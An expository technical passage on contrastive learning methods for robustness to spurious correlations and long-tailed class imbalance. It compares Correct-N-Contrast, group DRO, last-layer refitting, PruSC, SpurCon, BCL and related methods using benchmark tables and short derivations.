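If the training images have class labels, a second photograph from the same class can replace an edited copy as the positive. For example, a waterbird on land can be the positive for a waterbird on water. The same approach works for cues that no program can cut out, such as gender in a photograph of a person's hair. Such pairs are hard to find because a spurious correlation makes them rare.

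### Why class labels alone are not enough

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the sizes of the four Waterbirds training groups. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. (Their text matches the numbers to the groups in the wrong order.)

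With the supervised contrastive loss, the positives for a waterbird on water are the other 1,112 waterbirds, and 1,056 of them (95%) are also on water. Its negatives are the landbirds, 95% of which are on land. The background therefore distinguishes positives from negatives almost as well as the bird does.

A short calculation shows how little the loss favours the bird. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the class, with values $\pm b$, and one for the background, with values $\pm a$, where $a^2+b^2=1$. The background signs of two birds of the same class have an average product of $(0.95-0.05)^2=0.81$, and those of two birds of different classes have an average product of −0.81. The average similarity to a positive minus the average similarity to a negative is

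$$(b^2+0.81a^2)-(-b^2-0.81a^2)=2b^2+1.62a^2 .$$

An encoder that records only the background achieves 1.62 out of a possible 2. Now suppose that every positive has the other background and every negative has the anchor's background. The difference becomes

$$(b^2-a^2)-(-b^2+a^2)=2b^2-2a^2,$$

so recording the background now does as much harm as recording the bird does good.

### Correct-N-Contrast

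The method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Correct-N-Contrast* approximates this second situation without cue labels for the training images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the class labels and store its prediction for each training image. Such a classifier tends to follow the cue, so its prediction serves as a guess of the cue.
2. For each anchor, draw positives that have the same class but a different prediction.
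3. Draw negatives that have a different class but the same prediction.
4. Train a new network on a weighted sum of two losses, $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$. The first is the supervised contrastive loss on the chosen images, and the second is the usual classification loss.

If the guesses are right, a waterbird on water gets its positives from the 56 waterbirds on land and its negatives from the 184 landbirds on water. The negatives then share the anchor's cue, as in Proposition 2 of Robinson and colleagues, and always belong to a different class. The program also uses waterbirds on land as anchors, with waterbirds on water as positives and landbirds on land as negatives. Each Waterbirds batch uses 17 positives per anchor, nearly a third of the waterbirds on land.

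The first classifier must not fit the training data too well. A large network can fit every training image, including the waterbirds on land. Its predictions would then match the labels, and no two images of the same class would have different predictions. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training after a few passes. In their main experiments they also replace the classifier's predictions with clusters of its embeddings, one cluster per class, which worked equally well or better.

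They leave out SimCLR's projection head because, with it, the embedding could still encode the background. Adding the head lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 82.4%.

### A bound on the gap between groups

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about distances between groups. For a class $y$, let $D(y)$ be the average distance between the embeddings of two images from different groups of that class, taking the pair of groups that are furthest apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

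$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)\;\le\;B\,C_1\,D(y)+C_2\max_g\sqrt{\frac{8\log(G_y/\delta)}{n_g}} .$$

The left-hand side is the gap between the class's worst-group loss and its average loss. $B$ limits the size of the linear head's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the head's output, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. $G_y$ is the number of groups in the class, and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$.

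If two waterbirds' embeddings are a distance $d$ apart, the head's outputs for them differ by at most $Bd$, and their losses by at most $C_1Bd$. Averaging this bound over all pairs gives the first term, which bounds the difference between the groups' average losses. The second term accounts for the difference between the training images and the population they came from.

The theorem bounds the gap between the losses, but not the losses themselves. An encoder that maps every photograph to the same point has $D(y)=0$ and treats all groups of a class equally, but its classifier cannot distinguish between the classes. An extension of the theorem to all classes together includes the average loss, divided by the smallest class's share of the data. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, so the average loss is multiplied by 4.3.

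The second term is also large for small groups. With 56 waterbirds on land, two groups and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.73, so even if the two groups of waterbirds had identical embeddings, the bound would allow a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. The proof also treats the network as if it had been fixed before the training images were drawn. This matters because networks can fit the rare training images perfectly and fail on new ones, as Sagawa and colleagues observed on this dataset.

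In one of the paper's experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the average distance between anchors and positives, leaving out the negatives. On Waterbirds the distance between groups fell by about two thirds, but the embeddings then carried more information about the background than about the bird. The paper's table for this experiment lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% and an average of 82.3%, which must be an error because the worst group can't score above the average. According to the text, worst-group accuracy fell, so the two figures are probably swapped.

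### Group DRO and the main comparison

Group DRO minimises the worst-group loss by giving groups with higher losses more weight during training, so it requires a group label for every training image. A network that fits all its training images has almost no loss left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong penalty on the network's weights or early stopping, and worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

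The other methods in the comparison don't use group labels in training. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. Learning from Failure (LfF) is similar but trains both models together. GEORGE clusters an ordinary model's embeddings and applies group DRO to the clusters. EIIL and PGI infer groups on which an ordinary model behaves as differently as possible. CIM learns to alter the images.

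Zhang and colleagues tested four datasets. Their Colored MNIST has five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of the training digits have the colour that goes with their class. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the cue is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
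|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 0.0 / 20.1 | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 | 58.6 / 92.1 |
| LfF | 0.0 / 25.0 | 78.0 / 91.2 | 77.2 / 85.1 | 58.8 / 92.5 |
| GEORGE | 76.4 / 89.5 | 76.2 / 95.7 | 54.9 / 94.6 | – |
| PGI | 73.5 / 88.5 | 79.5 / 95.5 | 85.3 / 87.3 | – |
| CIM | 0.0 / 36.8 | 77.2 / 95.6 | 83.6 / 90.6 | – |
| EIIL | 72.8 / 90.7 | 77.2 / 96.5 | 81.7 / 85.7 | 67.0 / 90.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 / 90.2 | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 |
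| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4 / 90.9 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 68.9 / 81.7 |
| Group DRO | 78.5 / 90.6 | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 | 69.8 / 89.0 |

Averaged over the four datasets, Correct-N-Contrast's worst-group accuracy is 3.6 points above that of Just Train Twice and 0.9 points below that of group DRO. On CelebA, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 7.7 points over Just Train Twice, from 81.1% to 88.8%, although their own table lists Just Train Twice at 81.5%. PGI reached 85.3%, so the lead over the best rival is 3.5 points. The lead is 4.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 point on Colored MNIST, the latter well within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, the method is slightly behind Just Train Twice in worst-group accuracy and more than nine points behind in average accuracy.

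Zhang and colleagues also tried DANN, using the first classifier's predictions as the domains. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, far below that of ordinary training. In this dataset, 98% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, so making the two backgrounds look alike to the classifier also makes the two classes look alike. Correct-N-Contrast avoids this because it pulls together only images of the same class.

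### What the sampling contributes

To find out which part of the sampling rule matters, Zhang and colleagues relaxed it in three ways. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1 | 75.0 |
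| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5 | 88.8 |

Choosing by class alone did no better on Waterbirds than ordinary training, as the two-coordinate calculation would suggest. Changing how positives were chosen brought most of the improvement. Requiring negatives to share the anchor's prediction but not its class added another 6.3 points on Waterbirds and 9.6 on CelebA. If negatives only have to share the prediction, many belong to the anchor's class and are false negatives.

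They also tested wrong guesses, on Colored MNIST. They started from the true colours and replaced each with a random one with probability $p$. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | $p=0$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 78.4 | 70.2 | 53.8 | 43.6 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 80.6 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 53.2 |

At an error rate of 1%, random replacement gives about 0.8% of the digits in a class a wrong colour label, while only about 0.4% have an unusual colour. Roughly two thirds of the positives for an ordinary digit therefore share its colour, although they were meant to differ. Accuracy still fell by only four points, so a minority of correct pairs seems to be enough for much of the benefit.

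With true cue labels, Correct-N-Contrast outperformed group DRO by 2.1 points on Colored MNIST, 0.2 on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. These differences are too small to show that a contrastive loss makes better use of group labels.

### Does the first classifier follow the cue?

The guesses are useful only if the cue causes the first classifier's mistakes. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that methods like Just Train Twice can fail when the first model overfits the training data. A model might also make mistakes because some photographs are blurred, and pairing sharp birds with blurred ones would not teach it to ignore the background.

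Zhang and colleagues report that their first model's prediction matched the background in 94.7% of the Waterbirds training images. A perfect bird classifier that ignored the background would match it in 95.0% of them, because bird and background agree that often. Only the 240 images where they conflict can show which one the model follows. The final accuracy is better evidence that the predictions were useful, since replacing them with the true backgrounds raised it only from 88.5% to 90.1%.

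To get a first model that follows the cue, Zhang and colleagues pick the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation data. They choose the second model's settings by worst-group accuracy on the same data. Both steps require group labels for the validation images, so the method cannot handle a cue that nobody has identified. Most rival methods have the same limitation. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that earlier methods that infer groups all tune their settings on a validation set with many examples of the rare groups.

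### Refitting only the last layer

If labelled validation images are available, they could also be used for training. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, discard its last layer and fit a new linear head on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. This is the same balanced head as in the earlier Waterbirds experiments, but the encoder is trained with labels.

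It can only work if ordinary training puts the core feature into the embedding. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, starting from ImageNet weights, and tested them on the usual backgrounds and on plain grey. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training images | Usual backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background independent of bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
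| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background classified birds well when the background was removed. Its features represented the bird, whether it learned them in this training or kept them from the ImageNet weights, but its head relied on the background.

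Networks trained on images that combine an easy digit with a harder picture gave similar results, so the ImageNet weights are not the whole explanation. When the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new head could classify the harder picture almost as well as if the digit had been absent. At 100%, this still worked when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. The failure on cars and trucks agrees with Shi and colleagues' result on joined digits and vehicles, where the supervised encoder had lost the information about the vehicle.

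Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to examine what group DRO changes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they refitted the last layer of both networks on balanced data, accuracy on the worst group was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90.0% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, none of the group methods they tried improved on ordinary training by more than 1–2% after refitting. Group DRO's advantage evidently came mostly from the last layer's weights.

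An ordinary network with a refitted last layer does better than Correct-N-Contrast on Waterbirds (91.1% against 88.5%), which seriously challenges Correct-N-Contrast's assumption that the embedding itself has to change. Refitting also takes far less computation, since it is a logistic regression, whereas the contrastive stage took 32 hours on CelebA with one graphics processor. But Izmailov and colleagues did not test Correct-N-Contrast. The informative experiment would be to refit the last layers of a contrastive network and an ordinary one on the same balanced images.

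Refitting trains on group labels, whereas Correct-N-Contrast uses them only to choose settings. Refitting also leaves the cue in the embedding, so another head later fitted on correlated data will have the same problem. Correct-N-Contrast removed nearly all measurable information about the background on Waterbirds, but a good deal of information about gender remained on CelebA.

Other researchers have found limits to refitting. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy with features selected from all layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that, on medical images, refitting can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible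 to spurious cues.

Kirichenko and colleagues got considerably better results with held-out images than with reused training images, whose embeddings the network has already fitted. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) applies the same idea by training the encoder on one part of the training data and the classifier on the other. The method compared favourably with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

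### Clusters in place of predictions

In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) try to avoid using group labels, even for validation. They start from an ordinary network that correctly classifies about 99% of its training images, which leaves too few mistakes to use for guessing the groups. Instead, they divide its embeddings into eight clusters. On CelebA, the clusters matched gender slightly better than hair colour: 97.3% of images had the majority gender of their cluster, and 97.0% had its majority hair colour.

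Positives share the anchor's class but come from a different cluster. Negatives come from the anchor's own cluster, whatever their class. Because each cluster contains mostly one class, most negatives share the anchor's class. The loss is designed to push them away from the anchor to break up the cluster. Restricting negatives to other classes worked less well, which Le and colleagues attribute to a shortage of such images in each cluster.

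Their method, PruSC, keeps the network's weights and learns which of them to delete. It removes about half of the weights, using the contrastive loss to decide which, then briefly retrains the rest on a subset balanced by class and spread evenly over the clusters. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Group labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | None | 49.7 | 74.9 | 34.4 |
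| PruSC | None | 89.7 | 82.5 | 75.1 |
| Refitted last layer | Training and validation | 88.3 | 91.5 | 77.7 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 88.7 | 87.0 | 59.0 |

(Le and colleagues also list Correct-N-Contrast, but the row repeats the figures that Zhang and colleagues gave for group DRO.)

In the skin-lesion data, nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch on the skin, but no malignant case does. Le and colleagues created the missing group for testing by pasting patches beside malignant lesions. PruSC did well on this group without training on any examples of it, while group DRO and refitting needed artificial examples in their training data.

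The contrastive loss accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison on CelebA with a smaller network, retraining on the balanced subset without deleting any weights reached 78.9%. Deleting weights with the contrastive loss and then retraining gave 89.6%. Accuracy was only 43.7% when Le and colleagues skipped the retraining, and 41.8% when they retrained but left out the contrastive loss while deleting weights, so the two steps evidently depend on each other.

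PruSC is clearly behind on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues point out that in this dataset's validation set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water, so balancing these images by class also balances the groups, without using group labels. Refitting a last layer on a class-balanced sample from the validation set gave 92.6% in an experiment they cite, but a sample from the training set gave 75.5% in their own experiment. Methods that train or tune on this validation set may therefore look better than they would on data where the cue is still correlated with the class.

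Clusters can also capture cues that nobody has named. Le and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA with gender labels only, then compared it with PruSC on several other attributes. For the rare combination of hair colour and beard, accuracy was 92.1% with PruSC and 86.0% with group DRO. But when they divided the images by hair colour and age, PruSC's worst-group accuracy was 82.0%, lower than the ordinary network's 88.2%.

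### A few labelled images and a patient number

If someone can name the cue, labelling it may take only a few examples. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) ask an expert to label ten images from each group, or 40 in total for two classes and a cue with two values. A frozen pre-trained encoder turns these images into embeddings, and the average embedding for each value of the cue serves as its prototype. Every other image gets the cue label of the nearest prototype. The method therefore doesn't need to train a first classifier and rely on its mistakes to identify the cue.

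SpurCon also uses an identifier, such as a patient number. A patient with a collapsed lung may have one X-ray before doctors insert a chest tube and another afterwards. The two scans share the disease and the anatomy but differ in the tube, which is the cue. Nadir and colleagues divide an anchor's positives into three sets and weight them differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}} .$$

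All positives share the anchor's class. $P_1$ contains those with the anchor's identifier but a different cue, $P_2$ those with the same identifier and the same cue, and $P_3$ those with a different identifier. The weights $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3$ are 4, 2 and 1. Dividing by the size of each set keeps the common pairs from dominating the rare ones.

The calculation with the two coordinates suggests why the weights have to be unequal. When 95% of images follow the correlation, the average product of the cue signs is −1 in $P_1$, 1 in $P_2$ and 0.81 in $P_3$. Equal weights give an average of $(-1+1+0.81)/3=0.27$, so the pull still favours recording the cue. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give $(-4+2+0.81)/7=-0.17$, so the pull works against recording it. Nadir and colleagues tested this on artificial images with a 95% correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with the ordinary supervised contrastive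 loss, 60.3% with equal weights and 80.7% with decreasing weights.

SpurCon trains only a small network on top of the frozen encoder, followed by a linear head. The main tests used Waterbirds, chest X-rays with support devices as the cue, and skin images with rulers as the cue. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Encoder | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
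| Linear head | Frozen CLIP or BiomedCLIP | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Linear head, weighted by inferred group | Frozen CLIP or BiomedCLIP | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Trained ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| Refitted last layer | Trained ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
| SpurCon | Frozen CLIP or BiomedCLIP | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP for medical images, so on the medical tests SpurCon starts from a more suitable encoder than Just Train Twice or refitting. The weighted linear head is the fairer comparison because it uses the same embeddings and inferred cue labels as SpurCon. This head accounts for most of the improvement over the plain head on all three datasets. The contrastive stage adds 7.7 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on the chest X-rays and 6.4 on the skin images.

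Even these gains need some caution. On Waterbirds, the identifier is the bird's species, a much finer label than waterbird or landbird, and the linear head does not get it. The skin test set has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler. If these are the worst group, a difference of 6.4 points amounts to fewer than two images, though Nadir and colleagues averaged SpurCon's result over five runs. They did not compare SpurCon directly with Correct-N-Contrast.

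The inferred labels were least reliable on the skin images. The area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking, was 80.9% there, compared with 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on the X-rays. Nadir and colleagues then added further errors to the skin data. With 20% of the expert's labels wrong, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 58.9%, which is about what the weighted linear head achieved. With 20% of the inferred labels wrong, it fell to 54.7%. The expert's errors lower accuracy less because each prototype averages 20 images.

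## Long-tailed data, with and without labels

Waterbirds on land are a rare group within a common class, but in long-tailed data whole classes are rare. A classifier can fail on these classes even without a misleading cue, because it has seen few examples of them. Contrastive training adds another difficulty because it draws an image's positives and negatives from the batch, which rarely contains two images of a rare class.

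Researchers usually make long-tailed datasets by removing images from balanced ones. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each. The most common version of CIFAR-100-LT keeps

$$n_i=500\times 100^{-i/99},\qquad i=0,\dots,99$$

images of class $i$, rounded down. The largest class has 500 images, the smallest has 5, and the total is 10,847. The 35 classes with more than 100 images contain about 81% of the data, and the 31 classes with 20 or fewer contain about 3%. The test set has equally many images of every class, so the smallest class counts as much as the largest. Papers also report accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), few-shot classes (fewer than about 20) and the medium classes in between.

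### What imbalance costs without labels

In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) trained encoders with and without labels, each kind on both a balanced dataset and an imbalanced one with the same number of images. Imbalance reduced accuracy considerably less for the encoders trained without labels, especially when they were tested on a different dataset.

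They explain this by features that are useless for telling the frequent classes apart but useful for the rare ones. Suppose the frequent classes are cars and trucks and the rare class is fire engines. Cars and trucks come in all colours, so a supervised encoder has almost no reason to record colour. A contrastive encoder can use colour to tell one car from another, and a linear head can later use it to pick out the fire engines. (This only works if the augmentations leave colour intact.)

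Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Damaging Contrastive Learning*, nevertheless found contrastive training vulnerable to imbalance. A comparison by Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025), in *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, gives an idea of the size of the effect. They trained SimCLR on balanced and long-tailed subsets of equal size and fitted a linear head. The table also lists their results for the method of Jiang and colleagues, which pairs the encoder with a pruned copy of itself, and for their own method, which adds images from outside the dataset. Accuracy in per cent was:

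| Dataset | Training | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, balanced | 85.4 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, long-tailed | 82.4 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pruned copy, long-tailed | 86.7 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR with outside images, long-tailed | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR, balanced | 49.0 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
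| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR, long-tailed | 51.5 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pruned copy, long-tailed | 58.5 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR with outside images, long-tailed | 63.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Imbalance lowered SimCLR's score by 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8 on CIFAR-100. Some of the drop on CIFAR-10 may come from the classification head. Hoang and colleagues fitted it on "the entire data with labels", which could mean the long-tailed labels. A head fitted on those would favour the frequent classes regardless of what the encoder had learned.

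These figures don't contradict Liu and colleagues, who claimed only that supervised training loses more, because Hoang and colleagues did not train a supervised encoder for comparison. A method that loses less accuracy can still be less accurate. In *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026) trained encoders for 90 passes over ImageNet-LT, which has 115,800 images in 1,000 classes of 5 to 1,280 images each, and tested them on 11 other datasets. With the encoder frozen, SimCLR averaged 56.4% and ordinary supervised training 64.2%. SimCLR did better when they fine-tuned the whole network, averaging 79.6% against 76.3% for supervised training.

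Using the pruned copy raised few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.1 points and many-shot accuracy by 7.0. The method therefore seems to have improved the embeddings in general, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to correcting the imbalance.

### The preference for equal-sized clusters

Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) identified a way imbalance could harm the embeddings themselves. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* they show that SimCLR, SwAV and several related methods favour features that divide the data into clusters of equal size. SwAV explicitly requires each batch to spread evenly over the clusters. In SimCLR the preference comes from the push term.

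The approximation used earlier for random bits shows how. An encoder that records only the cluster cannot tell an anchor from the negatives in the same cluster. If cluster $k$ contains a fraction $p_k$ of the data, about $Mp_k$ of the $M$ negatives are in it, and the anchor's loss is about $\ln(Mp_k)$. The average loss is

$$\sum_k p_k\ln(Mp_k)=\ln M-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is largest when all clusters are equally big. It is also the amount by which the clustering lowers the loss compared with an encoder that cannot tell any images apart. For a feature that divides the data in two, the reduction is:

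| Division of the data | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.06 |
| The smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT against the rest | 0.004 |

This preference for clusters of equal size also matters for spurious features. If half the photographs in a dataset are indoors and half outdoors, recording the background lowers the loss about twice as much as recording a class that makes up 10% of the images. The preference does little harm on balanced data, where the classes are equal in size. Assran and colleagues found that it can hurt on imbalanced data, and that embeddings of real imbalanced datasets improved when they trained for cluster sizes that follow a power law, with a few large clusters and many small ones.

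The same calculation fits Liu and colleagues' explanation. A feature found only in a rare class barely lowers the loss, whereas red paint on vehicles lowers it noticeably because many cars and trucks are also red. So a rare class should do well if the features that identify it also vary among the frequent classes, and badly if they don't. That could be why imbalance does much more harm on some datasets than on others, although none of these experiments tests this directly.

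### Adding images from outside the dataset

If rare classes have too few images, unlabelled images from elsewhere might fill the gap. Hoang and colleagues take them from an out-of-distribution collection, such as 300,000 random images from the web for CIFAR. Their method has five steps:

1. Group the embeddings of the long-tailed images into clusters.
2. Estimate how likely each cluster is to contain rare classes.
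3. Select 10,000 outside images close to the cluster centres, taking more for the clusters that seem rare.
4. Train an encoder on both sets of images, with each image's three nearest neighbours as extra positives. A second loss separates the long-tailed images from the outside ones.
5. Copy this encoder and continue training the copy on the long-tailed images alone, with the original as a guide.

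The second step uses density, on the assumption that images of frequent classes lie close together. For image $i$, take the set $Z_i$ of its embedding and its $K=10$ nearest neighbours. The score is

$$s_i=-\frac{1}{K(K+1)}\sum_{\substack{z,z'\in Z_i\\ z\neq z'}}e^{\cos(z,z')} .$$

If the similarities are all 0.9, the score is −2.46, and if they are all 0.3, it is −1.35, so a higher score means a sparser neighbourhood. The method averages the scores within each cluster. This helps because a single image may be isolated for reasons other than rarity. For example, a blurred photograph of a common animal could have few close neighbours.

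In the last step the guide chooses which images to compare. Each anchor $i$ gets one positive from among its five nearest neighbours and one negative from the cluster farthest away. If $y$ denotes embeddings from the copy, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the similarities that the guide assigns to the two pairs, the loss is

$$(1+w^+)\big(1-\cos(y_i,y_i^+)\big)+(1-w^-)\big(1+\cos(y_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

The copy pulls pairs together most strongly when the guide scores them as similar, and pushes them apart most strongly when the guide scores them as dissimilar. Another term keeps all the similarities in a batch close to the guide's.

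The choice of negatives mattered. On CIFAR-10, the encoder from the fourth step reached 88.5% accuracy. Training it further on the long-tailed images with an ordinary contrastive loss, which uses random negatives, lowered this to 83.3%. Choosing the pairs with the guide gave 89.2%, and also weighting them gave 90.3%. The ordinary loss reduced accuracy by 4.4 points on many-shot classes and 4.3 on few-shot classes. False negatives are a plausible cause, but if they were the only one, frequent classes should have lost more than rare ones.

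The full method improved on SimCLR by 14.7 points on CIFAR-100, but imbalance had lowered SimCLR's result by only 0.8 points, so most of the gain cannot come from repairing the imbalance. Extra images and better positives would presumably help on balanced data as well.

Comparing chosen outside images with random ones is a fairer test of the sampling. Hoang and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet-100-LT, which has 12,000 training images. With random outside images, accuracy was 70.0% overall and 62.7% on few-shot classes. COLT, an earlier method that also selects images for the rare clusters, reached 72.2% and 66.6%, and the new method reached 74.4% and 69.8%. The new method's gain over random sampling was about twice as large on few-shot classes (7.2 points) as on many-shot classes (3.6 points), as it should be for a remedy for imbalance. But the outside images came from ImageNet-R,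 and some of its paintings and other renditions probably show the rare classes.

### Positives in a batch of 256

Class labels seem to offer a simple remedy, since every image of a rare class can then be a positive for the others. The difficulty is getting two of them into one batch. With random batches of 256 images from CIFAR-100-LT, the expected numbers are:

| | Largest class | Smallest class |
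|---|---|---|
| Other images of the anchor's class in the batch | 11.7 | 0.09 |
| Positives, counting two views of each image | 24.5 | 1.2 |
| Chance that the anchor's own second view is its only positive | almost 0 | 91% |

For the smallest class, the supervised contrastive loss is therefore nearly the same as the unsupervised one, with the anchor's second view as the positive and about 510 negatives. The negatives are just as imbalanced across classes, so if all similarities are about equal, as they roughly are early in training, the 35 many-shot classes account for 81% of the repulsion on any anchor from a rare class.

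Balanced contrastive learning (BCL), which dates from 2022, changes the denominator of the loss. For an anchor $i$ of class $y$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{|B_y|}\sum_{j\in B_y}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{m\in B_k}e^{z_i\cdot z_m/\tau}},$$

where $B_k$ contains the batch's views from class $k$, without the anchor, and $K$ is the number of classes. Each class now enters the denominator through its average, so the 35 many-shot classes supply about 35% of the push instead of 81%. The method also adds a learned centre for every class to every batch. No class is ever absent, and a rare anchor always has at least two positives, its second view and the centre of its class.

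Parametric contrastive learning (PaCo), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2021, also adds learned centres but weights the positives differently. An anchor's class centre has weight 1 and each of its other positives a smaller weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log q_{c_y}-\alpha\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log q_p .$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to a candidate among all other views in the batch and all centres, and $c_y$ is the centre of the anchor's class. The loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, which gives

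$$q_{c_y}=\frac{1}{1+\alpha|P(i)|},\qquad q_p=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha|P(i)|}.$$

The centre gives anchors from frequent and rare classes more similar targets. With $\alpha=0.05$, the target for the centre is 0.45 in the largest class and 0.94 in the smallest, a factor of about two. In the ordinary supervised contrastive loss, the target for each positive is $1/|P(i)|$, which is 0.04 in the largest class and 0.84 in the smallest, a factor of about 20.

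### Comparing the losses in one framework

Jeong and colleagues compared several contrastive losses under the same conditions. Their network has one encoder and two heads. One head classifies images with a loss that corrects for class sizes, and the other computes the contrastive loss. Only the contrastive loss differs between the rows below. The last row is their own variant, fully balanced contrastive learning (FBCL). iNaturalist has 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species. Accuracy in per cent was:

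| Contrastive loss | ImageNet-LT, many | ImageNet-LT, few | ImageNet-LT, all | iNaturalist, all | CIFAR-100-LT, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 65.0 | 36.2 | 55.2 | 70.1 | – |
| Supervised contrastive | 65.8 | 36.1 | 55.8 | 70.4 | 51.5 |
| BCL | 65.8 | 36.2 | 56.0 | 71.3 | 51.7 |
| FBCL | 66.4 | 37.5 | 56.6 | 72.2 | 52.1 |

On ImageNet-LT, adding labels to the contrastive loss did not improve accuracy on few-shot classes. This is expected, because a class with 20 images contributes an average of 0.04 images to a batch of 256. BCL did not help these classes either, which is more surprising because it supplies a centre for every class and balances the negatives. The gain of 0.8 points from SimCLR to BCL came from many-shot and medium classes. On iNaturalist, few-shot accuracy did rise, from 69.9% to 71.1%.

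BCL balances the loss of each anchor but then averages over all anchors, most of which belong to frequent classes. FBCL removes this remaining imbalance by averaging within each class first and then over the classes.

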